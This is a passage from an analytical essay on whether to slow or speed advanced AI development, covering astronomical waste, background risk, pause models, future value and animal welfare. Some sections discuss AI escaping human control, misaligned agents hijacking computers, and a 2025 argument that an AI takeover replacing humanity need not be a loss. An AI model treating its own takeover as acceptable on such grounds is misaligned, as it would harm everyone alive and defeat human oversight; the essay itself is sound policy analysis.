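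The figure rises if computers can run human minds. Bostrom assumed that a star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a brain takes about 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once, and a second of delay would mean roughly 10²⁹ fewer lives.

On the total view, this is an enormous loss. Bostrom assumed the lives would be worth living, which he called a weak assumption. Most people think human lives are already worth living, and a civilisation able to settle other galaxies could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. Someone who thinks the present world is bad because of animal suffering can accept Bostrom's assumption, since it concerns only future lives.

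According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, Bostrom used the phrase in his title to mean the value lost by starting to spread late, but writers now often use it to mean the value lost if civilisation never spreads at all.

### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though these numbers show a year of delay losing so many lives. The loss is that large only because the future could contain so many lives, and it is a tiny share of them. If civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore save as much of the future, on average, as ten million years of delay would lose.

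Bostrom is concerned with existential risk, the risk that intelligent life from Earth will go extinct or have its potential permanently and drastically limited. He thinks utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, should make reducing this risk their overriding priority. Any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so even a slight effect on the odds of survival matters more than the lost time.

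The expansion of the universe barely changes this. Ord (2020) acknowledges in *The Precipice* that entire galaxies move out of reach every year, but the share lost is only the five-billionth given earlier. That figure follows from the model in *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021). The region people could still reach is a sphere with a radius of about 16.7 billion light years, and each year of delay shortens that radius by roughly one light year. Because a sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, the share lost is 3 ÷ 16.7 billion, or about one part in 5.6 billion. If it also matters how early people arrive, because they want to collect starlight before the stars burn out, the 3 becomes a 4.

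If the chance of a good transition is 50 per cent, raising it to 51 per cent increases the expected value of the future by a fiftieth. If each year of delay loses one part in five billion of that value, it would take 100 million years of waiting to cancel the gain. At the much higher rate that MacAskill suggested for a universe with competing aliens, a millionth a year, it would take 20,000 years.

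### When the sign of the present still matters

The same reasoning applies to the years that a delay adds. Suppose the present is worth either +1 or −1 a year and a delay lasts five years. A good transition leads to a future worth 1,000,000 present-years, meaning a million times as much value as one present year contains, counted as good. A failed transition leaves nothing. The delay moves the future back without shortening it. Its value then depends on what it does to the odds:

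| Effect on the chance of a good transition | Present worth +1 a year | Present worth −1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Up by 1 percentage point | +10,005 | +9,995 |
| Up by 5 in a million | +10 | 0 |
| No change | +5 | −5 |
| Down by 5 in a million | 0 | −10 |
| Down by 1 percentage point | −9,995 | −10,005 |

The added years contribute only +5 or −5, so a change of five in a million in the odds would cancel them. A delay that raises the odds by a full percentage point is therefore clearly good even if the present is bad, and five more good years would not come close to making up for a drop of the same size.

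The sign can change the answer only if the future is worth less than a certain amount:

**threshold, in present-years = length of the delay ÷ change in the odds**

If a five-year delay changes the odds by one percentage point, the threshold is 5 ÷ 0.01, or 500 present-years. That could be 500 years at the present's level, or 50 years at ten times that level. A one-year delay with the same effect has a threshold of 100 present-years, and a twenty-year delay that changes the odds by a tenth of a percentage point has a threshold of 20,000.

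A present-year may be very large if insects count. Suppose there are a billion insects per person, each with 0.002 of a person's capacity for welfare and an average position of −0.01. They contribute −20,000 a year for each person's +0.6. A future worth a million years of today's human welfare would be worth only about 30 present-years. An extra percentage point in the chance of survival would be worth 0.3 of a present-year, and five more years as bad as the present would outweigh it.

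This exception applies only if delay adds years of insect suffering, and delay adds none if the insects would live on unchanged after the transition. The exception also doesn't apply if the future is as large as Bostrom imagines. He imagines 10²³ people, more than ten trillion times today's population, so one year of that future would outweigh about 300 million years of the present world, even counting insects.

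### Other dangers during the wait

Another catastrophe could also end civilisation during the delay. If this risk is 0.1 per cent a year, a five-year delay reduces the expected value of the future by about 0.5 per cent. With a 60 per cent chance of a good transition, the expected future in the example is worth 600,000 present-years, so the loss is about 3,000 present-years, which is 600 times as much as the added years contribute.

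The delay therefore has to raise the odds by 0.3 percentage points to offset background risk. If it raises them by one point, the net gain is 0.7 points. Whether the present is good or bad on balance then matters only if the future is worth less than about 700 present-years, instead of 500.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a situation, and a step risk comes from making a particular change. A family living below an unstable cliff faces a state risk every night. Leaving by the only road, which is also dangerous, is a step risk because they have to drive it just once. If workers are repairing the road, the family has to weigh a safer drive against more nights below the cliff.

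Damon Binder applied this to advanced AI in 2021, in a small model that Bostrom summarises in a note. Let A(t) be the chance of a good transition if it happens at time t, and let δ be the yearly background risk. The chance that civilisation both survives the wait and makes a good transition is:

W(t) = e^(−δt) × A(t)

Differentiating this gives Binder's rule, which is to keep waiting as long as:

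**A′(t) ÷ A(t) > δ**

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of success grows by a larger proportion each year than the background risk, δ, takes away. If the risk from AI shrinks at a constant rate k, waiting stops being worthwhile when that risk falls to δ ÷ (k + δ). The table gives the results when the risk from AI falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year, which makes k about 0.105.

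| Background risk per year | AI risk at the best launch date | Wait if AI risk is 20% now | Wait if AI risk is 50% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |

With the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's basic model for people alive today gave waits of only 8 months and 9.4 years. These waits are shorter than those for humanity as a whole mostly because the model gives each person a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which has the same effect as background risk has for civilisation. Humanity can wait longer because new people replace those who die.

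Binder's rule does not depend on whether the present world is good or bad on balance, because Binder assumes the future is so valuable that any happiness or suffering before the transition makes no difference.

Binder's rule also shows why countries might launch advanced AI too early. A government that fears defeat in a nuclear war may face a 1 per cent yearly risk to its own survival, even if humanity's risk is only 0.1 per cent. It would want to launch once the risk from AI fell to 8.7 per cent, although humanity would do better to wait until that risk fell to 0.9 per cent. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 15 to 8 per cent could even do harm if it led that government to launch at once.

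### How large background risk might be

Bostrom judged the state risk of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of his book for an online reading group, includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have never seen a sign of another civilisation. There must be a step, known as the Great Filter, that almost nobody gets past between a bare planet and a civilisation spread across space.

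If that step still lies ahead, something will probably stop us too. It is unlikely to be advanced AI, because an AI that destroyed its makers and spread through space would be as visible as its makers would have been. Other dangers, including ones nobody has thought of, would then be worse than they look, and waiting would be riskier.

One reader replied that the known dangers don't seem nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which makes it more likely that the hard step is behind us. Another pointed out that an AI could destroy a civilisation without then spreading through space. The objection is a reason to be less sure that background risk is low, but it doesn't provide a yearly figure for Binder's rule.

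Economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give another reason to doubt that stopping technological development is safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, they argue that once a dangerous technology exists, further development can make people safer by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making societies richer, and so more willing to spend on safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

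This result applies less directly to a pause in AI, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version considers speeding up all technologies together. A pause would hold back only AI while other technologies, including vaccines and new weapons, continued to develop and people continued to get richer. The clearest drawback would be losing whatever protection advanced AI could have provided against the other dangers.

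A pause also leaves existing AI systems in use. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If developers paused only after building agents that capable, each month of the pause would be more dangerous than a month of pausing today.

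### What safety research can do with the time

This matters only if delay changes the odds, and nobody has measured how much it does. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company developing AI that could escape human control. In the model, the danger in any month comes partly from running the current system (a state risk) and partly from building a stronger one (a step risk). Accumulated safety knowledge reduces both.

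In this model, slowing down does not by itself reduce the total danger. The company takes the same steps later and runs dangerous systems for more months along the way. A delay helps only if researchers learn enough in the meantime.

Gan's numerical scenario relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group. At full speed, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The group thinks that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits could reduce this to about 40 per cent. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger to produce the same reduction.

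The calculation uses cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.386. A year's pause for research multiplies H by 0.356, reducing it to 0.493, but running the existing system during the pause adds 0.018. The total of 0.511 gives a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

If research is half as productive and the full-speed risk is still 75 per cent, the same equation gives a risk of 57 per cent after the pause. If research achieves nothing, the pause raises the risk to about 76 per cent. The risk also depends on how the company uses its computers. Gan assumes that if all the computers serve customers during the pause, learning runs at half its usual speed. If the company moves the ones it was using to build stronger AI into safety research, learning runs at more than twice its usual speed.

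If a one-year pause cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, it would hardly matter whether the present is good or bad on balance. A future worth just three present-years would justify the pause even if the added year were bad. But 75 per cent is far above most estimates. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent. If the full-speed risk were 5 per cent and research worked equally well, the pause would reduce it to about 2 per cent, and the future would have to be worth roughly 30 present-years to justify a bad added year.

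The scenario shows what follows if the AI Futures Project is right about what a pause could achieve, but it doesn't test whether the group is right. Amodei has a more direct reason for optimism. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. Lifland replies that even with AI helping them, researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence. Both may be right, since a year of research can greatly reduce a risk without making it small.

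Slower development could also help for a reason that Gan's model leaves out. In his model, step risk depends on how far a company advances, not how fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), agree that running the same dangerous experiments sooner doesn't change their total risk. But if doubling the number of experiments in a year more than doubles that year's risk, faster growth makes the transition more dangerous. For example, a company that rushes out several new systems together might miss a warning from the first that would have changed how it built the others. In that case, going slower would reduce the risk even without extra safety research.

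Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a July 2026 proposal to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. According to the proposal, this would give governments more time to work out policy, soften job losses, and make it easier to keep AI under control.

### Whether careless developers catch up

A pause helps less if it applies only to the most careful developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan uses this as a deadline and asks whether a company can meet it while keeping the monthly chance of catastrophe below a fixed limit.

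In the scenario, the final system would start out about 57 times as dangerous as that limit allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all the company's computing power, so the work would take about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the normal 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, researchers cannot meet both the limit and the deadline.

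Lifland wants an international deal because the long slowdown he calls for would far outlast the United States' lead over China. He hopes an early pause would show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If talks fail and China is determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing its lead.

The number of competitors matters as well as the identity of the leader. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, each company puts more into speed, so advanced AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Past a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches advanced AI.

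A pause that gave new competitors time to enter could therefore make the race more dangerous once it resumed. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, regulation of resources and binding commitments can help in some circumstances, and a government could use a pause to put such measures in place. In their model, the outcome depends on how companies divide their resources when they start again, which a pause doesn't change by itself.

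### What happens when a pause ends

Computers and algorithms may keep improving during a pause in AI development. When the pause ends, developers could have far more computing power than they would otherwise have had at the same stage, which researchers call an overhang. Bostrom worries that this could lead to explosive advances that are more dangerous than steady progress, and that the world would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems. In a more extreme case, the pause might last until superintelligence could run on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody could then control who built it.

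The summary in *Superintelligence 27* adds that plentiful hardware gives small projects a better chance of success. Small projects are less likely than large ones to take safety seriously, and a sudden advance would leave everyone else less time to respond.

Yet the main policy that Gan examines depends on the same growth in computing power. In one version, the company does only safety research for a year, during which its computing power quadruples. It then develops AI at the original pace, which now takes an eighth of its computers instead of half, and uses the rest for safety research. Even if research is only 69 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent. The company's customers lose about 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

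The extra computing power is therefore dangerous only if developers can use it to go faster. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power for AI research doubles its speed, so a company free to use half its computers for that research after the pause would at first develop AI twice as fast as before. A pause could lose much of its benefit this way if no rules governed what came after it.

### Who gains power during a pause

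The proposal that Axios describes predicts that a slower pace would keep power from becoming concentrated in a few companies and countries. Bostrom fears that a pause could concentrate power. Enforcing the pause might require a strong system of control that pushed the world towards totalitarianism. If military projects were exempt, people planning a coup might have access to powerful AI and face less public scrutiny. An international agreement could also lead to secret programmes, or to conflict over accusations of cheating.

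These fears apply much more to a long global ban than to the measures proposed in 2026. Governments can require companies to admit auditors, or to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successor, without monitoring everyone's computer use. Enforcing a twenty-year global ban on building advanced AI would take far more surveillance, especially if the hardware kept getting cheaper.

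Calls for a pause can also make a later pause harder to get. Bostrom points out that if people ignore warnings and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop listening to those who gave them. But he says even unsuccessful calls could lead to more money for safety research.

On this evidence, a pause of several months by the leading companies is more likely to improve the odds of a good long-term future than to worsen them, provided they spend it on safety research and limit how quickly development resumes. A pause of many years looks much less promising unless rivals agree to it too.

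Even someone unsure whether a delay would help may not need to know whether the present world is good or bad on balance. Suppose a five-year delay will either raise or lower the odds of a good long-term future by two percentage points. Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will raise them expects an average gain of 0.4 points. Subtracting 0.3 points for background risk leaves 0.1. If the future is worth a million present-years, that gain is worth 1,000 present-years, compared with 5 for the added years. The added years would change the decision only for someone whose confidence that delay helps was within about a hundredth of a percentage point of 57.5 per cent, where the expected gain equals the background risk.

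### Discounting and short futures

If we discount the future, whether the present is good or bad on balance can again determine whether delay is good, because discounting shrinks the value of the distant future much more than that of the next five years. For example, a civilisation might begin in a thousand years, last for ever, and be ten trillion times as valuable each year as the present. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, its whole future would be worth only a few dozen years of the present world. A one-percentage-point change in the chance of reaching it would then be worth less than one such year, so five added years would matter more.

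Discounting also weakens the case for waiting, because delayed benefits count for less. In Binder's rule, the discount rate is added to background risk. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, background risk of 0.1 per cent and AI risk falling by 10 per cent of its level each year, the best time to launch is when AI risk reaches 23 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent without discounting. A five-year delay would have to raise a 60 per cent chance of success by about 10 percentage points to be worthwhile, not counting the value of the added years themselves.

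Bostrom says his conclusion can survive some discounting, which is true if the rate is low enough. At 0.1 per cent a year, for example, the best launch date comes when the AI risk is about 1.9 per cent, so the case for waiting is still strong.

A short future has a similar effect even without discounting. If advanced AI did not reduce other dangers and civilisation still faced a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year, it would last another hundred years on average. At the present's level, those years would be worth 100 present-years, so an extra percentage point of success would be worth only one present-year. The delay would then be harmful if it added five years at −1, but good if it added five at +1. The case for putting safety first is therefore strongest if a good transition leads to lasting safety as well as good lives.

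If civilisation ends on a fixed date, the delay may also use up a noticeable part of a short future. With a 60 per cent chance of success and equal value in every year after the transition, losing the last five years cancels a gain of one percentage point in that chance if the future would have lasted 300 years. If it would have lasted a million years, a gain of three in a million offsets the loss.

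## Whether the world after advanced AI would be better than nothing

The case for putting safety before speed depends on civilisation being worth having if it survives the transition. If the expected future contains more bad than good, a delay that makes survival more likely could do great harm.

### If the future is worth less than nothing

In the earlier worked example, a five-year delay raised the chance of a good transition from 60 to 65 per cent. Now suppose people still come through the transition safely and stay in control, but the world they then build is worth −10 a year for a hundred years instead of +10.

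| | Future at +10 a year | Future at −10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Added years | −5 | −5 |
| Better odds of coming through the transition | +50 | −50 |
| Background risk | −3 | +3 |
| **Total with a moving end** | **+42** | **−52** |
| Final years lost if the end is fixed | −30 | +30 |
| **Total with a fixed end** | **+12** | **−22** |

Background risk now counts in favour of the delay, and with a fixed end the delay also removes five bad years. If the delay had no effect on the odds, its value would be −2 with a moving end and +28 with a fixed one, so postponing a bad future can be a gain even when the added years are bad too. The delay is harmful in the table because it makes that future more likely.

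A delay could also make the future better, which is a separate effect. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, writes the value of the future as a sum over time of three factors:

**V = sum of P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)**

P is the probability that civilisation lasts until time t, N is the expected number of beings alive then, and Q is the average value of their lives. Only Q can be negative. If it is, raising P or N makes things worse, but raising Q still helps. In the example, a delay that improved the later world from −10 to −5 units a year would gain about 300 units, six times the harm from better odds of survival. Sittler complains that the phrase "existential risk" does not make this distinction, because it covers extinction, a small population and a miserable population.

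People who expect a bad future therefore have a better option than hoping for extinction. Sittler suggests that they bargain with the optimists. If one side works to prevent extinction and the other to bring it about, part of their effort cancels out. Both sides could instead work to improve Q, with the pessimists accepting expansion into space in return for more attention to preventing suffering.

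Human extinction may not leave the world empty. Another intelligent species could evolve on Earth, aliens could settle the space that people would have used, or an uncontrolled AI could spread in their place. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that pessimists should take this especially seriously, because those replacements would probably share fewer of our values and do worse. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a replacement, a pessimist should still prefer extinction unless the replacement would be more than five times as bad as human expansion. If people die out because an AI takes over and spreads, a replacement is certain, so it only has to be slightly worse than human expansion for a pessimist to prefer that people survive. One critic of the essay tentatively suggests that such an AI would cause slightly less suffering than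 people would.

### Reasons to expect a good future

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that people often create good things for their own sake but rarely do so with bad things. Someone might plant a garden to enjoy it. A farmer who crowds hens into cages wants to produce eggs cheaply, and would usually be just as happy to do so without hurting the hens. As people become more able to get what they want, we should expect them to create more good things and have less need to cause harm.

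Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a similar argument in 2018 by comparing the preferences of future agents with those we would have after long reflection. Future agents may be wiser and have more time to think, in which case their preferences should partly match our reflective ones. If their preferences drift away instead, they will most likely want things we neither value nor mind, because wanting the exact opposite of what we want is only one of a vast number of possibilities.

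Agents who are indifferent to others can do enormous harm as a side effect. But if computers can run minds that feel, a civilisation could also design minds for extreme bliss or agony. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such minds would produce much more welfare or suffering from the same resources than digital minds built to do a job. Since they expect far more agents to want bliss than agony, they think total welfare could be positive even if most agents didn't care about their digital workers.

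Whether the world after advanced AI would be better than nothing depends on how much more effort goes into helping than into deliberate harm. In a related estimate of whether people would relieve or cause more suffering in space, the two authors assumed a ratio of 40 to 1. Their critic would accept 10 to 1 at most, which would mean people cause more suffering than they relieve. The ratio matters more if suffering is easier to produce than happiness. If one unit of resources spent on agony did as much harm as twenty units spent on bliss did good, the good would outweigh the harm at 40 to 1 but not at 10 to 1.

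Sittler sees reason to hope that whoever is in charge will have good lives, because people with power over their own lives can usually improve them and could choose not to have descendants if life became unbearable. Most bad lives would then be those of beings without such power, such as animals or digital workers. The survival instinct could keep even powerful people living bad lives, but Sittler finds it plausible that they would be able to stop.

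Later generations might also correct our mistakes. They could study the likely results of settling other planets and decide against it, an option that disappears if humanity dies out. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz give this only modest weight, because people wise and selfless enough to call off expansion for moral reasons would probably have made it go fairly well anyway. The worst futures are more likely to have indifferent or malicious rulers, who would not call it off. In a model where the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and +0.9, the chance to decide later adds only 0.07.

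A civilisation that has sent out self-copying probes may also be unable to call them back. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* concludes that some effort should go into preventing the worst outcomes in advance, but states that this is not a reason to make extinction more likely.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that expansion into space looks positive on most, though not an overwhelming majority, of the views on which welfare matters, and negative only on strongly suffering-focused views. Their argument from preferences supports this fairly well for beings who hold power, but for everyone else it relies on a guess about how many powerful beings will care about them.

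### Reasons to expect a bad future

A 2022 review of the arguments on both sides had less encouraging results. Its author scored how strongly each argument pointed to a good or a bad future, then combined the scores in several ways. About 30 per cent of the totals were highly negative, 40 per cent weakly negative, 30 per cent weakly positive and hardly any highly positive. These percentages describe different ways of adding up subjective scores, so they don't mean that the future has a 70 per cent chance of being bad. Many of the arguments also overlap, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice.

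The review does describe many routes to a bad future. People who don't want suffering for its own sake may still want things that involve it, such as war games, revenge, or experiments on simulated minds. People can also use suffering as a threat. A ruler might threaten to torture thousands of simulated copies of a rival unless the rival hands over territory. A threat that works never has to be carried out, and nobody gains by threatening a rival who is known never to give in. But some threats would probably fail, and the ruler might carry them out so that later threats are believed.

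Expansion could also spread suffering that already exists. Brian Tomasik, a longtime writer on reducing suffering, has pointed out that huge numbers of wild animals suffer hunger, disease and predation, and that such animals might be simulated on computers. Sittler, who draws on his work, says that if wild animals have bad lives, civilisation does harm by taking ecosystems to other planets but probably does good if it leaves them behind. If wild animals have good lives, the reverse is true.

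A one-in-a-million chance that people will fill a million planets with wildlife like Earth's adds as much expected wildlife as there is on Earth today. For someone who thinks wild animals suffer on balance, that could cancel out the benefit of removing all wild animal suffering on Earth.

Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at Wild Animal Initiative, explained in March 2026 why spreading wildlife beyond Earth worries some people more than others. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, and has no idea which is greater in nature, should expect more wildlife to make no difference on average. On a suffering-focused view, expansion is much more dangerous, because the most anyone can do for Earth's animals is reduce their suffering to zero, while the amount of new suffering elsewhere could be almost unlimited.

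### How a future can fall short

A future can also lose most of its possible value without anything so obviously terrible happening. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, with very little suffering among animals or digital beings. They argue that even this world could be far from the best possible, because it might be tiny compared with what civilisation could achieve across many galaxies. In other worlds that seem pleasant, people might own digital beings who deserve rights, or ban some of the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural.

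Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors. These might include happiness, freedom and diversity, each with a random score between 0 and 1. Because the scores are multiplied, one low score can make the total value low. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than 99.9 per cent of others has a value of about 0.48, and fewer than 2 per cent of futures reach even half that value.

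None of this shows that the future would be worse than nothing, since every future in the model has a positive value. A contributor to *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against treating a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as barren or neutral. Today's world with all the harm removed might also achieve only a tiny fraction of that value, yet most people would be delighted to live in it.

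The model can produce bad futures if it subtracts suffering from the total. A very good future may need happiness, freedom and diversity together, whereas intense pain alone may make a future very bad. Subtracting 0.04 for suffering from every future in the five-factor model brings the average just below zero, although the best futures are still excellent. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that a future full of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value on a critical-level view, which counts a life as improving the world only if its welfare is above some positive level.

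Even if the future is certain to be positive, the value of delay depends partly on how far that future would fall short of the best possible one. Suppose civilisation has a 60 per cent chance of surviving and would then achieve 5 per cent of the best possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gains 0.05 per cent of the best possible value. Raising the quality from 5 to 6 per cent gains 0.6 per cent, twelve times as much. Improving quality may be harder, but using the extra time only to make survival more likely could miss most of the benefit of a delay.

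### What a bad present says about the future

Even if the present world is bad on balance, a larger version of it may not be worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried to calculate the value of such a future, in which people settle space and take farmed and wild animals with them. The result was positive when they weighted each species by its number of neurons and negative when they used the square root of that number. They had little confidence in several other assumptions, and changing those could also reverse the result.

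Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect fewer animals per person in future, because wild populations have been shrinking and meat substitutes may become cheaper than meat. They point out that the record is short, since industrial society is about 200 years old and life on Earth may last another 500 million years. Someone making the same forecast centuries ago might not have thought of animals or other planets.

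It makes more sense to ask which causes of today's suffering would remain after advanced AI. Factory farms were not designed to cause pain. They exist because crowding animals is a cheap way to produce food, and a civilisation that could make the same food without animals would have little reason to keep them. Much of the suffering in nature comes from evolution, which may have made pain more intense than pleasure, but the designers of digital minds would not be under evolutionary pressure to do the same.

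People could easily remain indifferent to those without power after advanced AI arrives. Sittler lists past cruelty to women, minorities, children and petty criminals, and notes that most societies have since extended their concern to all humans but not to animals. Digital minds may be the next group to be neglected, and their owners could copy them by the billion. They could be even harder to sympathise with than chickens, since they might have no face or voice. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering caused by humans would not have foreseen factory farming, and someone making a similar forecast today could miss some new industry.

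Indifference causes large-scale suffering only where suffering is useful or costly to avoid. Sittler calls it an open question whether suffering will be either in future. An indifferent owner would have a reason to make digital workers suffer if fear or frustration made them work harder, but not if they did their jobs just as well without being able to suffer.

The present is therefore some evidence about the future, but probably not strong evidence. Suppose someone thinks two views of human nature are equally likely: that people will always neglect those who cannot resist them, or that people neglect them only while caring for them requires a large sacrifice. Suppose also that factory farms would be 90 per cent likely to exist if the first view were true and 60 per cent likely if the second were, since good substitutes for meat are still hard to make. Learning that factory farms exist should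 raise the person's confidence in the first view from 50 to 60 per cent.

Even weak evidence that the future will be bad can affect the value of a delay more than the added years themselves do. Suppose the future after a safe transition will be worth either +1,000,000 or −1,000,000 present-years. If a bad present lowers the chance of the good version from 60 to 55 per cent, the expected value of a safe transition falls from 200,000 to 100,000. A delay that raises the chance of a safe transition by one percentage point is then worth 1,000 present-years instead of 2,000. By comparison, changing the value of five added years from +1 to −1 each lowers the delay's value by only 10.

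If the chance of the good version fell below 50 per cent, making survival more likely would be harmful. Whether the present is good or bad on balance could therefore change the answer, but because of what it suggests about people, not because a delay adds more years of it. Someone who thinks the present is bad because of factory farms has much more reason to revise their view of people than someone who thinks it is bad because of insect suffering, which nobody causes on purpose and hardly anyone could yet relieve.

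### Animals after advanced AI

Advanced AI might end animal farming by making better food or by killing everyone, or it might leave farming in place and even help it spread. The argument that AI should come sooner for the sake of farmed animals depends on AI making better food. Killing everyone would also end farming, but anyone who wants AI sooner for that reason wants a catastrophe to happen.

There are good reasons to think AI could replace animal farming. Eckerström Liedholm finds this plausible because raising a whole animal to eat parts of it is inefficient, and cheap meat grown from cells could remove the economic reason for it. Even after a substitute is invented, regulators would have to approve it, shops and restaurants would have to sell it, and people would have to be willing to eat it, though many distrust highly processed food. Several American states have already banned the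 sale of meat grown from cells. Better technology could also help farmers keep animals more intensively.

Eckerström Liedholm puts the chance that AI goes well for animals, if it goes well for humans, at about 30 per cent. He counts AI as going well for animals only if their good experiences outweigh their bad ones, by a meaningfully better ratio than today. For humans, a world no worse than the present one is enough. These definitions explain part of the gap between the two outcomes, but he also worries that if developers succeed in giving AI the values of an average person today, those values will permit factory farming. A review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI found only two that explicitly mentioned animal welfare, though Anthropic has since added a reference to it in the document that describes how its AI should behave.

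He is even less sure that AI would help wild animals, since cheaper food doesn't help them. He also wouldn't simply tell an AI to maximise the welfare of all animals, because tiny sea creatures are so numerous that such an AI might treat the deaths of all humans as a small loss compared with making those creatures better off.

Eckerström Liedholm also guesses that the sooner AI arrives, the worse it will be for animals, because people will have had less time to think about them. If he is right, delay would both harm and help farmed animals. Suppose each year of factory farming does one unit of harm, and there is a 70 per cent chance that AI will end factory farming as soon as it arrives. Otherwise, factory farming will continue for a thousand years. A five-year delay then adds 3.5 units of harm on average, assuming that nothing else would end factory farming in the meantime. If the delay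 also raises the chance that AI ends factory farming from 70 to 71 per cent, it prevents about 10 units of harm.

Raising that chance by 0.35 percentage points would be just enough to offset the harm of the delay. So the case for hurrying is strong only if AI is almost certain to end farming whenever it arrives, or if waiting would make people care less about animals. The debate about values and lock-in is about whether people would care more.

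### If AIs replace people

In 2025 one writer argued that, at least for utilitarians, it is a mistake to treat an AI takeover as the loss of the whole future, as people who argue for delay usually do. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation at all, but AIs that killed or overpowered everyone could build their own civilisation, spread through space, and perhaps live good lives.

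Utilitarians count welfare equally whoever has it, so they have no reason to prefer human welfare to the same amount of AI welfare. The 2025 argument compares an AI takeover to one generation replacing another. The deaths of everyone alive would still be terrible, but the future would not be empty. Its author thinks many people who favour delay are relying on a preference for the human species. If the future is roughly as good with or without a takeover, the main question is how delay affects people alive today, who could miss out on medical advances. For them, the argument favours speed if they think the risk of extinction from AI is fairly low, for example below 15 per cent.

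The author leaves open that a utilitarian case for delay could succeed. Someone could argue that AIs would feel nothing, or would cause immense suffering. But the author complains that people who want a delay rarely make that case in any detail.

We can calculate how good an AI civilisation would have to be for the argument to work. Let k be its value as a share of a human civilisation's value. As in the earlier example, suppose a human future is worth 1,000,000 present-years and people have a 60 per cent chance of keeping control. A five-year delay raises that chance by one percentage point but carries a background risk, 0.1 per cent a year, of a catastrophe that would leave neither a human nor an AI civilisation.

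| Value of an AI civilisation (k) | Better odds of human control | Background risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +15,000 | −2,000 | +13,000 |
| 0 | +10,000 | −3,000 | +7,000 |
| 0.5 | +5,000 | −4,000 | +1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | −5,000 | −5,000 |

The delay is worthwhile only if k is below about 0.58. Even if an AI civilisation would be less good than a human one, the delay may not be worthwhile, because a nuclear war during the wait would prevent both. With a lower background risk, the threshold would be closer to 1, and with no background risk, the delay would be worthwhile for any k noticeably below 1. Whether the present is good or bad again makes almost no difference.

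The table assumes that a human future would be good. If it would be bad, a takeover by AIs that felt nothing would be better.

### What AIs would feel and want

The most common reply to the 2025 argument is that AIs may not be conscious. If nothing in their civilisation can feel, k is zero for anyone who cares only about welfare, whatever that civilisation achieves. The argument's author answers that many people who worry about AI also hold functionalist theories, on which consciousness depends on what a system computes rather than what it is made of. On those theories, an AI could be conscious in principle, but the AIs that took over might not be, since they might compute something quite different from what a brain computes.

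Uncertainty about whether AIs are conscious lowers k but does not make it zero. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AIs feel nothing, and otherwise their civilisation is as good as ours, the expected value of k is 0.5, which is just low enough to make the delay in the table worthwhile.

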